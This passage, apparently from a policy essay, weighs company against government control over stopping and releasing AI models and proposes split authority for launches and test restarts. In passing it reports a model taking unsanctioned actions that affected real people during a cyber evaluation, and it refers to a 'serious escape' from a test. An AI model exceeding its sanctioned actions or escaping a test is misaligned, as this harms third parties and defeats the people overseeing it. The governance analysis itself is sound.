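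One argument for company control is that a developer knows its model better than any official does. This is generally true, but the managers who restarted OpenAI's evaluations in July didn't understand what a team in their own company had seen in May. Government testers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then.

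A company can also act faster than an outside body. Its staff can stop a run within minutes, whereas a warning to the Australian government took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The company should therefore be able to halt a run without outside approval.

Political misuse is the most serious of the three dangers, and the Fable 5 order raised worries about it. Written reasons and quick access to a judge would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

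All three considerations support letting a company stop its own model, but they give much weaker support to letting it release the model without outside approval. Larkfield could keep the power to cancel a launch for any reason, while an independent body could refuse one on published grounds, so a highly dangerous model would need approval from both. Officials could not use this power to force a release that Larkfield thought unsafe. They could wrongly block a useful model, though, and patients or security teams might suffer while Larkfield appealed.

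The same division could work for tests inside a company. Staff would stop a run immediately after a serious escape, and an outside reviewer would have to agree before they restarted it. This could have helped in July only if someone had given the reviewer the observations from May, which OpenAI had failed to pass on to its own managers.
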